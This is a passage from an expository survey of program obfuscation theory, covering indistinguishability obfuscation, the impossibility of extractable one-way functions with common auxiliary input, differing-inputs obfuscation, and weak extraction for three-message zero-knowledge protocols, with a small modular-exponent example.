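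Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, gave a reason to doubt even this. They showed that no pseudorandom function has a virtual black-box obfuscation if a weaker kind of obfuscation exists and the attacker may have extra information, chosen without knowledge of the secret key. The extra information is an obfuscated program that plays the part of D. It takes a program of limited length, runs it on a fixed list of inputs, and applies a secret function to the answers. An attacker with the obfuscated code can feed it in, but one who can only make queries cannot fit the same answers into a short enough program, because they look random and nobody can compress random data. The program in the puzzle computes a pseudorandom function, so a proof that its secret stays hidden needs a different notion of obfuscation.

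### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed such a notion, which their impossibility proof does not affect. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, is an efficient randomised procedure with two properties:

- For every circuit C, the circuit iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- For every efficient procedure T and any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same output on every input, the difference | Pr[ T(iO(C₀)) = 1 ] − Pr[ T(iO(C₁)) = 1 ] | is negligible in the security parameter.

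Some recent papers, such as *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026), also allow T to run on a quantum computer.

For example, one circuit might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1. Both give the same output for every input, so if someone pads the shorter circuit to match the longer one's length and obfuscates both, nobody can efficiently tell which is which. The definition does not guarantee this for circuits that differ on even one input.

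The attack with C and D is consistent with iO. It distinguishes C from Z, which give different outputs on input a, and the definition doesn't require the obfuscations of such programs to look alike. The three-part program is also consistent with iO. Anyone can recover its source code from any equivalent program, but they get the same source code whichever version they start from, so it doesn't tell them which version they had.

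If running time doesn't matter, iO exists. Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that goes through all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size produce the same output, so nobody can tell from it which one was obfuscated. This obfuscator puts the program in a standard form instead of scrambling it, and that form may display a secret openly. If every problem with easily checked answers also had a fast solution, the search would be fast. Efficient iO would then exist in a world without one-way functions, where it could not hide any witness from an efficient extractor.

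To prove that iO hides a particular secret, one needs an equivalent program that lacks the secret. Suppose program P stores the exponent 7, computes 2⁷ modulo 23 and prints the result, 13, whatever its input. Program Q stores 13 and prints it. Once the two programs are padded to the same size, their obfuscations are indistinguishable, so anyone who could find the exponent in the obfuscated P could find it about as often in the obfuscated Q. But anyone who has seen the number 13 can write Q, so in a large group, finding the exponent from Q would mean computing a discrete logarithm. iO therefore hides the exponent in P, provided that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The three-part program of Barak and colleagues has no counterpart to Q, because every equivalent program reveals the secrets.

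More generally, iO hides whatever any obfuscator can hide. Suppose that some other obfuscator B hides a secret of program C. If C is padded to the size of B(C), the two programs have the same size and compute the same function, so their iO obfuscations are indistinguishable. iO(B(C)) hides the secret, because anyone who could find it there could also find it from B(C) by applying iO themselves. The iO obfuscation of the padded program therefore hides it too. Barak and colleagues proved a version of this for attackers who try to tell two programs apart. The argument holds even if B is slow or nobody has discovered it. Cryptographers therefore call iO "best possible" obfuscation, although it may provide no protection at all.

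### How well established iO is

In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate for an efficient iO for all circuits. It relied on multilinear maps, which allow a limited number of multiplications of hidden exponents and a test of whether the result is zero. In the groups used so far, anyone can add hidden exponents, because gˣ·gʸ = gˣ⁺ʸ, but nobody knows how to multiply them efficiently in a large group. Other researchers proved that variants of the candidate have the virtual black-box property in an idealised model, where the attacker can use the map only through its permitted operations. But no obfuscator for all circuits can have that property once the attacker sees real code, so these proofs are weak evidence of actual security. In 2016 Bitansky and colleagues still described the assumptions behind all known candidates as strong.

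Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, derived iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had studied for other reasons:

- In certain pairs of groups with a map that can multiply two hidden exponents once, someone who has gˣ and gʸ from the same group cannot efficiently tell gˣʸ from a random element.
- Linear equations modulo a prime are hard to solve when every right-hand side is off by a small random amount. This is the learning-with-errors problem, on which Bitansky and colleagues based one version of their explicit extractor.
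- Linear equations modulo a prime are also hard to solve when most are exact but a small random fraction have arbitrary errors.
- Some pseudorandom generator stretches n bits to n¹⁺ᵗ bits, for a constant t above zero, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of bits of the seed.

The proof requires these problems to be subexponentially hard, meaning that they resist even attackers who take about 2 to the power nᶜ steps for some constant c above zero, which is far more than any polynomial. Lin (2021) reported that three assumptions were enough. In a survey, Jain and colleagues write that all earlier mathematical approaches depended on new assumptions, many of which turned out to be false. Their own assumptions are also unproven, but researchers had tested them for years before anyone used them to construct iO.

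Quantum computers can break this construction because they can efficiently compute discrete logarithms in the groups it uses. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) is one attempt at a replacement. Most candidates use learning with errors (solving noisy linear equations) and related lattice problems, for which nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm. The hard part is letting the user of the obfuscated program decrypt the result of a computation and nothing else. Designers do this by publishing hints along with the noisy equations, and they have to assume that the hints do not make the equations easier to solve.

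Attackers have found weaknesses in several of these assumptions, according to Hsieh, Jain and Lin's *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, which proposes a new one. In December 2025, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan called the existence of iO that resists quantum attacks the main pressing question in the area. They noted that all the lattice-based candidates rely on non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be broken. Their paper, *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, narrows the problem to obfuscating pseudorandom functions, which is enough to obfuscate every program if learning with errors is hard.

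iO still takes far too much computation for everyday use. In May 2025 the research group Privacy and Scaling Explorations (PSE) published a post announcing "the first signs of practical iO". A year later its project, *Machina iO*, was still at an early stage. The project's roadmap lists obfuscation of at least 64 bits as a goal for 2026 and gives its progress as 20 per cent. This does not affect theorems that assume iO, because they only require the obfuscator to run in polynomial time, however large the polynomial. But nobody is likely to come across a program obfuscated with iO in practice soon.

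The assumption that iO exists is fairly secure against ordinary computers, because it would fail only if one of a few well-studied problems turned out to be easier than researchers believe. It is much less secure against quantum computers, where it rests on recent assumptions of a kind that attackers have often broken. A theorem that uses iO to defeat extractors is therefore more secure when the extractors run on ordinary computers.

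### When extraction fails, something is obfuscated

Obfuscation is an obvious way to defeat an extractor. Canetti and Dakdouk proved that it is the only way in their interactive test, where a program has to print f(x, r) for an x of its own choice and a fresh random r. Their theorem says that exactly one of the following holds for every family of functions f that take random strings:

- The family is weakly extractable. For every efficient program that passes the test with non-negligible probability, and every probability distribution over its private input, some efficient extractor uses that input to find a suitable x with non-negligible probability.
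- The family is weakly obfuscatable. One can choose x from a distribution in which no value is too likely, and turn it into an efficient program that computes f(x, r) from r with non-negligible probability. Yet no efficient procedure that reads this program has more than a negligible chance of finding x or another input that fits.

Canetti and Dakdouk illustrate this with software that contains a licence key and can print new hashes of it. If nobody can find the key in the code, the software passes the test and every extractor fails on it. The theorem holds for any f, even one that nobody can compute efficiently.

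The theorem uses weaker definitions of obfuscation and extraction than are used elsewhere. The obfuscated program may often give wrong answers, it only has to hide x, and producing it may take any amount of time. The extractor may depend on the distribution of the program's private input, whereas the extractor of an extractable one-way function must be fixed before anyone chooses the auxiliary input. The obfuscation requirement is so weak that, by one corollary, every one-way function that ignores its random string counts as weakly obfuscatable. A program can store f(x) and print it on request, which is enough to pass the test, and finding x from its code means inverting f.

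For other functions, the theorem guarantees extraction. A perfectly one-way function hides all partial information about x, and its stronger form does so even from people with extra information, as long as that information doesn't let them find x. Suppose such a function includes its random string r in its output, and nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Anyone with an obfuscated program for x could then run it on r and check whether an output came from x. The function is supposed to make this impossible, so no such program exists, and every program that passes the test must have an extractor. Canetti and Dakdouk also strengthened the result for these functions by showing that, for every polynomial p, there is an extractor that fails in at most a fraction 1/p(n) of cases.

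The results are weaker for a program that receives a key k and prints a single value, because such a program is easier to obfuscate. The program must compute fₖ(x) for a hidden x, but it may use a different x for each key, as the program in the puzzle does.

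## A program whose secret cannot be extracted from its code

Bitansky and colleagues proved in 2014 that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, no one-way function is extractable against common auxiliary input of unbounded polynomial length. Every extractor can then be defeated, even when the program prints only a single value. The auxiliary input is common because the program and the extractor both receive it, and unbounded because the function's designer sets no limit on its length in advance. Their own explicit extractor is consistent with the theorem because it handles only auxiliary inputs shorter than the function's output.

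### A program that runs its auxiliary input

Hada and Tanaka described the underlying difficulty in 1998 in *On the Existence of 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, which uses a knowledge-of-exponent assumption for its three-message protocol. Under their version of the assumption, for every family of circuits that prints pairs of the form (gᵇ, hᵇ), another family prints essentially the same pairs along with b.

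This assumption gave them only a weak form of zero knowledge, in which the simulator can be a different circuit for each input length, with any information built in. They illustrated the weakness with a prover that tells the verifier, for an input of length n, whether the nth Turing machine accepts every input. No algorithm can compute all these answers. The protocol still satisfies the weak definition, because the simulator's circuit for length n can have the nth answer built in.

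In the usual form of zero knowledge, the simulator is a single program that receives the same auxiliary input as the verifier. To achieve this, Hada and Tanaka would have had to assume that extraction also works for programs with arbitrary auxiliary input. They called this stronger assumption unreasonable because, as Oded Goldreich had pointed out in a private communication, the program could be an interpreter that runs its auxiliary input as code. Its extractor would then have to reverse-engineer every circuit that prints a suitable pair.

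Bitansky and colleagues use the same kind of interpreter, which runs the circuit z on the key e. Tailoring the extractor to this program does not help, because the secret is in z, which is chosen only after the extractor is fixed.

### A different secret for every key

Hada and Tanaka's argument suggests that extraction is hard, but it doesn't provide a circuit that resists it. One candidate is a circuit that contains a fixed number x and prints fₑ(x) for any key e. Even if this circuit is obfuscated, the extractor can run it on any key it chooses, while fₑ only has to be hard to invert for a random key. If the family contains even one key whose function is one-to-one and easy to invert, the extractor can recover x from the circuit's output on that key.

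The circuit that Bitansky and colleagues use avoids this by taking a different x for each key. They describe the example as folklore, and their contribution was to prove that it works. The circuit, C, contains the secret key k of a pseudorandom function and takes two steps on input e:

1. It computes x = PRFₖ(e).
2. It prints y = fₑ(x).

The auxiliary input z is iO(C), the obfuscated circuit. Since obfuscation does not change a circuit's outputs, the interpreter always prints an output of fₑ, and a working extractor would have to find a preimage of that output. The extractor's designer may know exactly how C and the obfuscator work, including which pseudorandom function C uses. Only k and the obfuscator's random choices are secret.

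Queries on other keys do not help an extractor find x, so the proof would end here if obfuscated code revealed no more than queries do. But the result that casts doubt on virtual black-box obfuscation of pseudorandom functions also applies to C. *More on the Impossibility of Virtual-Black-Box Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2013) proves it for all pseudo-entropic functions. A function is pseudo-entropic if someone who has queried it everywhere except at one point cannot tell its value there from one that is really uncertain. C computes such a function, even though its outputs need not look like random strings.

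In their slides, Bitansky and colleagues point out that the proof needs less than a virtual black box. The program only has to hide the pseudorandom value at one key, the e that the extractor receives but cannot choose.

### Puncturing the secret key

A puncturable pseudorandom function has a procedure that takes its key k and a point e and returns a punctured key k′. Anyone with k′ can compute PRFₖ at every point except e. The value at e still looks random to them, even though they know which point is missing. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters had shown how to combine such functions with iO, and Bitansky and colleagues adopted their technique.

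The pseudorandom function of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali is already puncturable. It uses a generator that turns one seed into two, a left seed and a right seed. The function starts with the key k as its seed and applies the generator once for each input bit, keeping the left seed if the bit is 0 and the right seed if it is 1. The last seed is the function's value. The possible seeds form a tree, with k at the root and a value at every leaf.

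With two-bit inputs, the tree has four leaves: 00, 01, 10 and 11. To puncture the key at 10, one discards k and keeps two seeds. One is the root's left child, which gives the values at 00 and 01, and the other is the leaf at 11, which is itself a value. Neither can be used to compute the value at 10, because the generator only works down the tree. In general, the punctured key has one seed for each branch that leaves the path to the missing leaf. For 128-bit inputs and 128-bit seeds, the punctured key takes up two kilobytes, although the function has 2¹²⁸ values.

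A second circuit, C′, contains the punctured key k′ and a number y. It outputs y on the key e. On every other key, it computes the pseudorandom value with k′ and applies the one-way function, as C does. If y equals fₑ(PRFₖ(e)), then C and C′ give the same output on every input, but C′ never computes x. Since iO's guarantee only covers pairs of circuits of equal size, Bitansky and colleagues pad C to the size of C′ before obfuscating it.

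### An example with four inputs

A small example shows the difference between C and C′. It replaces the family of functions with the single function f(x) = 4ˣ mod 23, and the pseudorandom function with a list of four hidden values. As in the groups Hada and Tanaka used, the modulus is a prime of the form 2q + 1, with q also prime, and the powers of the base form a group of q elements. Here q is 11, so 4 has 11 different powers modulo 23.

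| Input | Hidden value x | Output 4ˣ mod 23 | What C stores | What C′ stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | the output 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 3 |

On input 3, C computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 23 and prints the remainder, 8. C′ has 8 stored and prints it. On every other input they do the same thing, so nobody can tell them apart by running them.

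At this size, neither program hides anything, because anyone who sees the output 8 can try the 11 possible exponents and find 7. In a group whose size has hundreds of digits, someone with C could still read the exponent in its code, while someone with C′ would have to compute a discrete logarithm to find it. A full-sized C also needs a pseudorandom function, because it could not store a separate value for each of 2¹²⁸ keys.

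### The proof

Suppose that an efficient extractor E sometimes finds a preimage when it gets a random key e and the obfuscated circuit iO(C). Its chance of success is

Pr[ fₑ(E(e, iO(C))) = fₑ(PRFₖ(e)) ] = ε,

where the probability covers the choice of e and k and all random choices of the obfuscator and the extractor. Bitansky and colleagues show in three steps that someone could use E to invert the one-way function with almost the same probability.

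**C′ replaces C.** The extractor E now receives an obfuscation of C′, which stores y = fₑ(PRFₖ(e)) and cannot compute the preimage. The two circuits have the same size and the same outputs, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscations apart. E must therefore succeed about as often as before. Otherwise, one could tell the obfuscations apart by running E on one of them and checking whether fₑ maps its answer to y. In the example, E receives a program that stores 8 but must still answer 7 about as often as when the program stored 7.

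The next step **replaces the hidden value with a random one**. The stored number y becomes fₑ(r), where r is a fresh random value independent of k. The circuit no longer agrees with C on the key e, so iO cannot justify this change, but puncturing can. C′ contains only the punctured key k′, and to anyone who has k′, the true value PRFₖ(e) looks just like a random r. Again, if E's success rate changed noticeably, one could tell the two values apart by building C′ with either value, obfuscating it, running E and checking the answer. In the example, replacing the hidden 7 with a random exponent, say 9, makes the program store 13 instead of 8. Its other entries, 5, 2 and 3, do not reveal the change.

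**An attacker can use the extractor to invert the function.** The attacker receives a random key e and a number y = fₑ(r), but not r. They choose their own key k, puncture it at e, build C′ with y in it, obfuscate the circuit, and run E on the result and e. This is the situation after the previous step, so E finds a preimage of y with probability at least ε minus a negligible amount. In the example, y might be 6. The attacker writes a program with 5, 2 and 3 as hidden values and 6 as the stored output for input 3. If E succeeds, it outputs 10, because 4¹⁰ leaves the remainder 6.

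If E succeeded one time in a hundred, this procedure would invert the one-way function almost one time in a hundred. By definition, no efficient procedure can do that, so ε must be negligible. Every efficient extractor therefore fails with probability at least 1 minus a negligible amount. This result is much stronger than necessary, since a single bad choice of z at each size would be enough to disprove extractability.

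In actual use, whoever makes z does not know which key e will come up. In the last step, z depends on e because it stores the challenge y for that key. Bitansky and colleagues note in their slides that iO hides this dependence. The inverter also needs the key in advance so that it can store its challenge for that key. If the extractor could pick the key, the inverter would have to guess which of exponentially many keys it would pick.

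The argument assumes only that E is efficient, meaning that it runs in polynomial time, so even n⁵⁰ steps are allowed. E may run the circuit step by step, record the signal on every wire, change single gates, or compare the code with other obfuscated circuits. If E succeeded with more than negligible probability, it would break the obfuscator, the pseudorandom function or the one-way function.

### What the theorem covers

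The theorem assumes only iO. If somebody claims to have an extractable one-way function, that function is one-way, and cryptographers can build puncturable pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. With iO, they can then construct C and show that no extractor for the claimed function works. If there were no one-way functions, there would be no extractable ones either. But the program with the unextractable secret requires both iO and one-way functions.

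The choice of function does not matter either. Each candidate family gets its own version of C that evaluates its functions. But Bitansky and colleagues note that a single version can work for every family whose running time stays below a given limit, if C contains a universal circuit and takes the function's description as part of its input.

Bitansky and colleagues also extended the theorem to functions for which the extractor may return some other witness instead of a preimage, as their own extractor does in the version based on learning with errors. The argument is the same, except that the inverter finds a forbidden witness. The argument holds even if checking the witness requires the original preimage, because the tester in the first two steps already has it. So if iO exists, no choice of witness can give an extractor that works for arbitrary common auxiliary input.

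The same limit applies to SNARKs, short proofs whose makers are supposed to know a witness. Bitansky and colleagues explain that SNARKs and extractable collision-resistant hash functions each imply an extractable function of this general kind. If iO exists, neither can have extractors that work for every common auxiliary input. Someone who checks a SNARK may still be right to conclude that the statement is true, but concluding that its maker has an extractable witness requires some restriction on the auxiliary input the maker receives.

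Building information into the extractor beforehand does not help. Bitansky and colleagues state that the result still holds if the program and the extractor each have their own auxiliary input in addition to the one they share. The theorem does not cover extractors whose only auxiliary input may depend on the program's auxiliary input.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Indistinguishability Obfuscation vs. Extractable One-Way Functions: One Must Fall*. The theorem does not determine which of the two exists. In 2014, a cryptographer could reasonably have believed that extractable functions in this strong sense exist and doubted that iO does. This position became harder to defend after Jain, Lin and Sahai published a construction of iO in 2020.

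### Whether the obfuscated program knows x

Bitansky and colleagues write that x "is actually known, but only by an underlying obfuscated computation". They mean that the theorem does not refute the intuition behind the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, that only a program that has x can print (gˣ, hˣ). The program C has x, since it computes x in its first step and uses it in the second. Obfuscation only prevents outsiders from finding it.

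Under the definition of knowledge by extraction, the obfuscated program does not know x. In their slides, Bitansky and colleagues equate effective knowledge with what can be efficiently extracted from the adversary, and nobody can efficiently extract x from iO(C). This conclusion depends on fixing the extractor before anyone chooses z. Once z exists, a short, fast procedure with k built in can find x for any key e by computing PRFₖ(e). The theorem rules out a general method for finding such procedures from the code.

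The proof provides an argument for the extraction view. For any key e, no efficient observer can tell iO(C) from iO(C′), and C′ can produce x only by inverting the function. Someone who was given y and knows nothing about its origin could write C′. Any efficient test for knowledge of x, applied to the code, must therefore almost always give the same result on both programs. Someone who insists that only iO(C) knows x has to accept that this knowledge makes no efficiently detectable difference.

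But this argument works for only one key at a time, with a different C′ for each key. The C′ for key e lacks the hidden value at e but can still compute the hidden values at all other keys. Extending the construction to all 2¹²⁸ keys would require a circuit that stores 2¹²⁸ outputs, which is far too large. It is therefore easier to believe that iO(C) lacks any particular x than that it lacks all of them, since a fairly small circuit has to produce the right output for every key.

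The circuit's maker can also prove where it came from by publishing k and the obfuscator's random choices. Anybody can then obfuscate C again, get the same code, and compute x for any key. People can therefore check the code's origin once they have this evidence, even if they could never have discovered it themselves, as with the factors of a large composite number.

However, a circuit obfuscated from C need not compute x on the way to y, because the definition of iO does not require it. The obfuscator of Barak and colleagues, which returns the first equivalent circuit in alphabetical order, would turn C and C′ into exactly the same code, so nothing in that code would make it an obfuscation of one rather than the other. This obfuscator is too slow for the theorem, but it shows that the claim of Bitansky and colleagues is certain only for C. For iO(C), the claim also depends on how the obfuscator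 works.

The extraction view is the useful one for cryptographers. Suppose a cheating verifier in a three-message zero-knowledge protocol gets its message by running z. The simulator needs x as a trapdoor to finish the conversation, but it cannot extract x from z, even though whoever made z used x. The proof that the protocol is zero-knowledge therefore fails, whether or not the verifier's program knows x in some deeper sense. The verifier may still learn nothing from the prover, but this method can no longer prove it.

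The extraction view is less convincing as an account of what a program contains. Extracting x shows that the program contains it, but someone who tries and fails may have either iO(C), whose maker put the means of computing x into it, or iO(C′), whose maker may never have had x. The failure does not help them decide which.

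## Which kinds of extraction remain possible

The proof that no extractor works depends on four conditions. The program and the extractor share one auxiliary input, this input may have any polynomial length, it may come from somebody who wants extraction to fail, and the extractor must accept whatever key it gets. Cryptographers have tried dropping each condition, which sometimes makes extraction possible and sometimes only leaves the question open.

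### An extractor with its own advice

With individual auxiliary input, the program and the extractor each have their own advice. Bitansky and colleagues let the extractor's polynomial-length advice depend on the program's advice in any way, even one that no efficient procedure could compute. For the obfuscated circuit in their proof, the extractor's advice can be k, the secret key of the pseudorandom function, which lets it compute the hidden input for any key e.

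Someone who has only the obfuscated circuit cannot find this extractor, but the knowledge-of-exponent assumption is only that one exists. Damgård and those who later used the assumption stated it for individual auxiliary input, or for programs with no advice. The theorem therefore does not contradict the assumption in either form.

The version with common auxiliary input is false if iO exists and discrete logarithms are hard. The function maps x to (gˣ, hˣ), and it is one-way if discrete logarithms are hard, because the second element does not help anyone find x. An attacker trying to find x from gˣ alone can choose h as a known power of g and compute hˣ. So the theorem applies, and the program that defeats every extractor is a circuit that computes x from (g, h) with a pseudorandom function and prints (gˣ, hˣ). If discrete logarithms were easy, the assumption would be true but useless, since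 an extractor could compute x from the output without looking at the program.

A program whose author computes each output from some x does not refute the individual version, because an extractor can have the author's secrets as its advice and repeat the calculation. A counterexample would have to print pairs (gˣ, hˣ) for random g and h although even its author could not compute x. Damgård's original intuition was that no such program exists, so the individual version expresses that intuition more faithfully.

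The individual version is enough for some purposes, such as proving that encryption withstands attackers who can request decryptions of ciphertexts they made. If attackers can make a valid ciphertext only when they know the message in it, they learn nothing new from its decryption. The security proof assumes that some attacker succeeds and derives a contradiction. This requires an extractor for that attacker to exist, but nobody has to find it.

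Zero-knowledge protocols usually need the common version, because a cheating verifier can carry information from one run into the next. A simulator can give this information to an extractor that needs nothing else. If the extractor also needs advice tailored to that information, the simulator may have no efficient way to compute that advice.

Bitansky and colleagues left open whether extractable one-way functions exist when individual auxiliary input is unbounded in length and common auxiliary input is either absent or limited in length.

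### Short auxiliary input

Extraction is possible if the function's designer limits the length of the auxiliary input in advance, because Bitansky and colleagues gave an explicit extractor that handles any auxiliary input shorter than the function's output. In 2016 the plain version of their function still relied on the less established assumption that there are delegation schemes whose proofs anyone can check. By 2020 cryptographers could construct such schemes from standard assumptions, as Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth noted in *Weakly Extractable One-Way Functions*.

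Messages that a cheating verifier has already received during a protocol count towards the limit. The three-message protocol of Bitansky and colleagues starts with a message from the prover, so they had to design a proof system in which a longer statement does not make this message longer.

They also built a two-message protocol, in which the verifier sends the first message. Some limit on the verifier's advice is unavoidable here, because Goldreich and Oren had shown that if the advice can be longer than the verifier's message, two-message zero-knowledge protocols exist only for trivial statements, however the simulator works. The advice could contain a message that an honest verifier prepared earlier. A simulator that doesn't have the honest verifier's random choices is in the same position as a cheating prover, so an argument like Goldreich and Krawczyk's shows that it can succeed only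 for trivial statements.

### Auxiliary input from a harmless source

One could require the extractor to succeed only on auxiliary inputs drawn from a particular probability distribution, rather than on every auxiliary input. It isn't enough that the inputs can be generated efficiently, since one can efficiently pick a random k and obfuscate the circuit C. Bitansky and colleagues suggest "benign" distributions, which are unlikely to produce a malicious obfuscated program. Their examples are uniformly random strings and encryptions of random strings, which are enough for many SNARK constructions.

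They knew of no impossibility result for benign distributions in 2016, and they listed as an open question whether extractable one-way functions exist for them. The uniform case also matters for the knowledge-of-exponent assumption. Even in the assumption's individual form, the extractor receives the program's coin tosses, so both have the same uniformly random string. If discrete logarithms are hard, a proof that no one-way function is extractable with uniformly random common input would therefore refute the original assumption too.

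### One bad distribution for many functions

In the theorem, the adversary builds a circuit against a family of functions that has already been proposed. Many applications allow the opposite order, because the designers of a system know what kind of auxiliary information it will produce and can choose a function to suit it. The theorem does not rule this out. Even the version of C with a universal circuit only covers functions below a given running time, and the designers can pick a slower one.

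Boyle and Pass tried to close this gap in *Limits of Extractability Assumptions with Distributional Auxiliary Input* (2013) with a single distribution that would work against all functions with outputs of a given length. They obfuscated Turing machines instead of circuits, which keeps the size of the obfuscated program independent of the function's running time. A circuit needs a separate gate for every step of a computation, but a Turing machine can repeat instructions, so a short one can run for a long time.

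It still depends on the length of the keys. In the proof, C′ stores the key e at which it differs from C in its construction, and the two programs must have the same size. Boyle and Pass therefore hash the key first. Their program takes the description of a function fₑ as its input and computes

x = PRFₖ(h(e)), then y = fₑ(x),

where h is a hash function with short outputs. The alternative program stores a pseudorandom-function key punctured at h(e), along with the value y. Whenever a key has the hash h(e), it prints y.

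But the two programs are no longer equivalent, so iO's guarantee does not cover them. With 1,000-bit keys and 256-bit hashes, about 2⁷⁴⁴ keys share each hash. The alternative program prints the same y for every key with the same hash as e, while the original evaluates a different function for each.

Boyle and Pass instead used a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, which Barak and colleagues had proposed alongside iO. It makes two obfuscated programs indistinguishable even if they differ on some inputs, as long as no efficient procedure can find such an input. Here, finding one means finding a second key with the same hash as e, which a collision-resistant hash function makes infeasible. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

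If this kind of obfuscation exists for Turing machines, along with suitable hash functions, then for each output length there is a single distribution that defeats the extractors of every function with outputs of that length. Under a further assumption about encryption, Boyle and Pass obtained a similar result for SNARKs. The distribution has to depend on the output length because the alternative program stores y. For the same reason, the result is compatible with the explicit extractor for short auxiliary input, whose function has outputs longer than anything the program receives. The result also doesn't apply to uniformly random auxiliary input, where Boyle and Pass still consider extraction plausible.

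### Doubts about differing-inputs obfuscation

Differing-inputs obfuscation, the stronger notion, may not exist. Garg, Gentry and colleagues describe two programs in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption with Auxiliary Input*. Both take a message and a digital signature. P₀ always prints 0, while P₁ prints 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. Finding an input on which they differ requires forging a signature, so a differing-inputs obfuscator should make them indistinguishable.

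The attacker also receives an obfuscated program R as auxiliary input. R contains the secret signing key and does the following with any program it receives:

1. It computes a hash of the program.
2. It signs the hash.
3. It runs the program on the hash and the signature, and prints the resulting bit.

R prints 0 when given an obfuscation of P₀ and 1 when given an obfuscation of P₁. It therefore tells the two programs apart however good the obfuscation is, provided that the obfuscated program fits into R's input.

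This is a counterexample only if R does not also help the attacker forge signatures. Garg and colleagues proved that queries to R don't help, because each one reveals a single bit about the signature of a new message. They conjectured that one can obfuscate R so that its code doesn't help either. If they are right, no differing-inputs obfuscation works for all programs and all auxiliary inputs.

Garg and colleagues could not show whether their conjecture or differing-inputs obfuscation is false, but they gave a reason to trust the conjecture more. Anyone who refutes it for a particular obfuscator and signature scheme can forge signatures, and anyone can check a forged signature. No such test exists for differing-inputs obfuscation. Their own attack on it is valid only if the conjecture is true, so nobody can confirm the attack by running it. Cryptographers also criticize the knowledge-of-exponent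 assumption for lacking such a test. But the conjecture was new at the time, so the absence of a known attack is only moderate evidence for it.

Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters (2016), in *New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation*, called the conjecture novel and ad hoc, and replaced it with iO. They used a signing key that one can puncture at a single message, much like the punctured key of a pseudorandom function. To show that the obfuscated program does not help anyone forge a signature, the proof punctures the key at each of the 2ᵏ k-bit messages in turn. Small errors add up over these steps, so iO and the one-way functions it uses must be subexponentially secure. Differing-inputs obfuscation for Turing machines does not exist if both of these do. Since differing-inputs obfuscation includes iO as a special case, subexponentially secure one-way functions are enough to rule out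 a subexponentially secure version of it.

The result doesn't apply to Turing machines whose input length has a polynomial bound fixed in advance, or to auxiliary input that is short compared with the programs.

Neither limit protects the first version of Boyle and Pass's theorem, posted in October 2013, which assumed ordinary differing-inputs obfuscation for Turing machines. Boyle and Pass later switched to a weaker assumption, public-coin differing-inputs obfuscation. It covers only pairs of programs for which nobody can find a differing input even after seeing all the random choices used to make them. This excludes P₀ and P₁, because anyone who sees those choices has the signing key. It still covers the programs in the theorem if the hash function stays collision-resistant when the random choices used to select it are public.

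The attacks with signatures therefore do not refute the revised theorem, but its assumption is much stronger than iO. Garg and colleagues cite a proof that iO suffices when two programs differ on only polynomially many inputs, and there are far more hash collisions than that. So the case against extraction is weaker when the designers know the distribution of auxiliary input before they choose the function.

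Banning auxiliary input may not keep harmful information out. Boyle and Pass point out that somebody can hide it in the programs by adding a special input on which both print the same harmful string. The obfuscator cannot remove the string without changing what the programs compute. If a version of Garg and colleagues' conjecture for Turing machines holds, this construction rules out general differing-inputs obfuscation even without auxiliary input.

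### An extractor that chooses the key

In 2020 Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth proposed another way around the theorem, one that puts no limit on the program's advice. A weak extractor receives the program's code and chooses a key e itself. It returns e, an input that fₑ maps to the program's output on e, and a certificate that e is valid. It must choose keys that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from randomly chosen ones.

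The certificate prevents an extractor from using a key with a known trapdoor. Some one-way functions have keys that one can generate together with a trapdoor, which makes the function easy to invert. An extractor could generate such a key, run the program on it and invert the output with the trapdoor. This would work on every program and reveal nothing about what any of them knows. Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth therefore require the function to be hard to invert for every valid key, not just for a random one.

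The last step of the impossibility proof, where the attacker stores the challenge y in C′ as the output for one key, fails for a weak extractor because it can choose to answer for another key. In the earlier example with four inputs, the attacker stored the challenge for input 3, but a weak extractor may choose input 2 and return the exponent 2, which the attacker had put into the program. With exponentially many keys, the extractor almost never picks the one with the challenge. If it picked that key noticeably often, anyone who knew the key could tell the extractor's choices from random ones.

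This makes weak extraction less useful to someone who has a particular output and wants the input behind it. The extractor finds the input for a key it chooses, and may not recover the original input.

However, this is enough for the simulator in a three-message zero-knowledge protocol. As in Hada and Tanaka's protocol, the trapdoor is an input that the function maps to the verifier's message. The prover first sends the key e, and anyone who uses the trapdoor must also prove that the key is valid. The simulator writes the whole conversation, including the first message, so it can use whichever key the extractor picks. Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth proved that weakly extractable functions suffice for three-message zero knowledge when combined with two standard tools, commitments and two-message witness-indistinguishable proofs.

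They also proved a converse for a generalised form, in which the extractor may find some other witness in place of a preimage. They turn a three-message protocol into a function as follows:

- A valid key consists of a false statement and the prover's first message.
- The function's output is the verifier's reply, and its input is the verifier's random choices.
- A witness is a third message that makes the verifier accept.

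Finding a witness is hard because it would amount to proving a false statement. The extractor picks a false statement that nobody can efficiently tell from a true one and runs the protocol's simulator on it. Because the two are so hard to tell apart, the simulator almost always produces an acceptable conversation, as it would for a true statement. With the same standard tools, generalised weakly extractable functions exist exactly when three-message zero-knowledge protocols exist whose conversations anyone can check. Since Goldreich and Krawczyk ruled out black-box simulators for three messages, a weak extractor has to use the program's code for more than answering queries.

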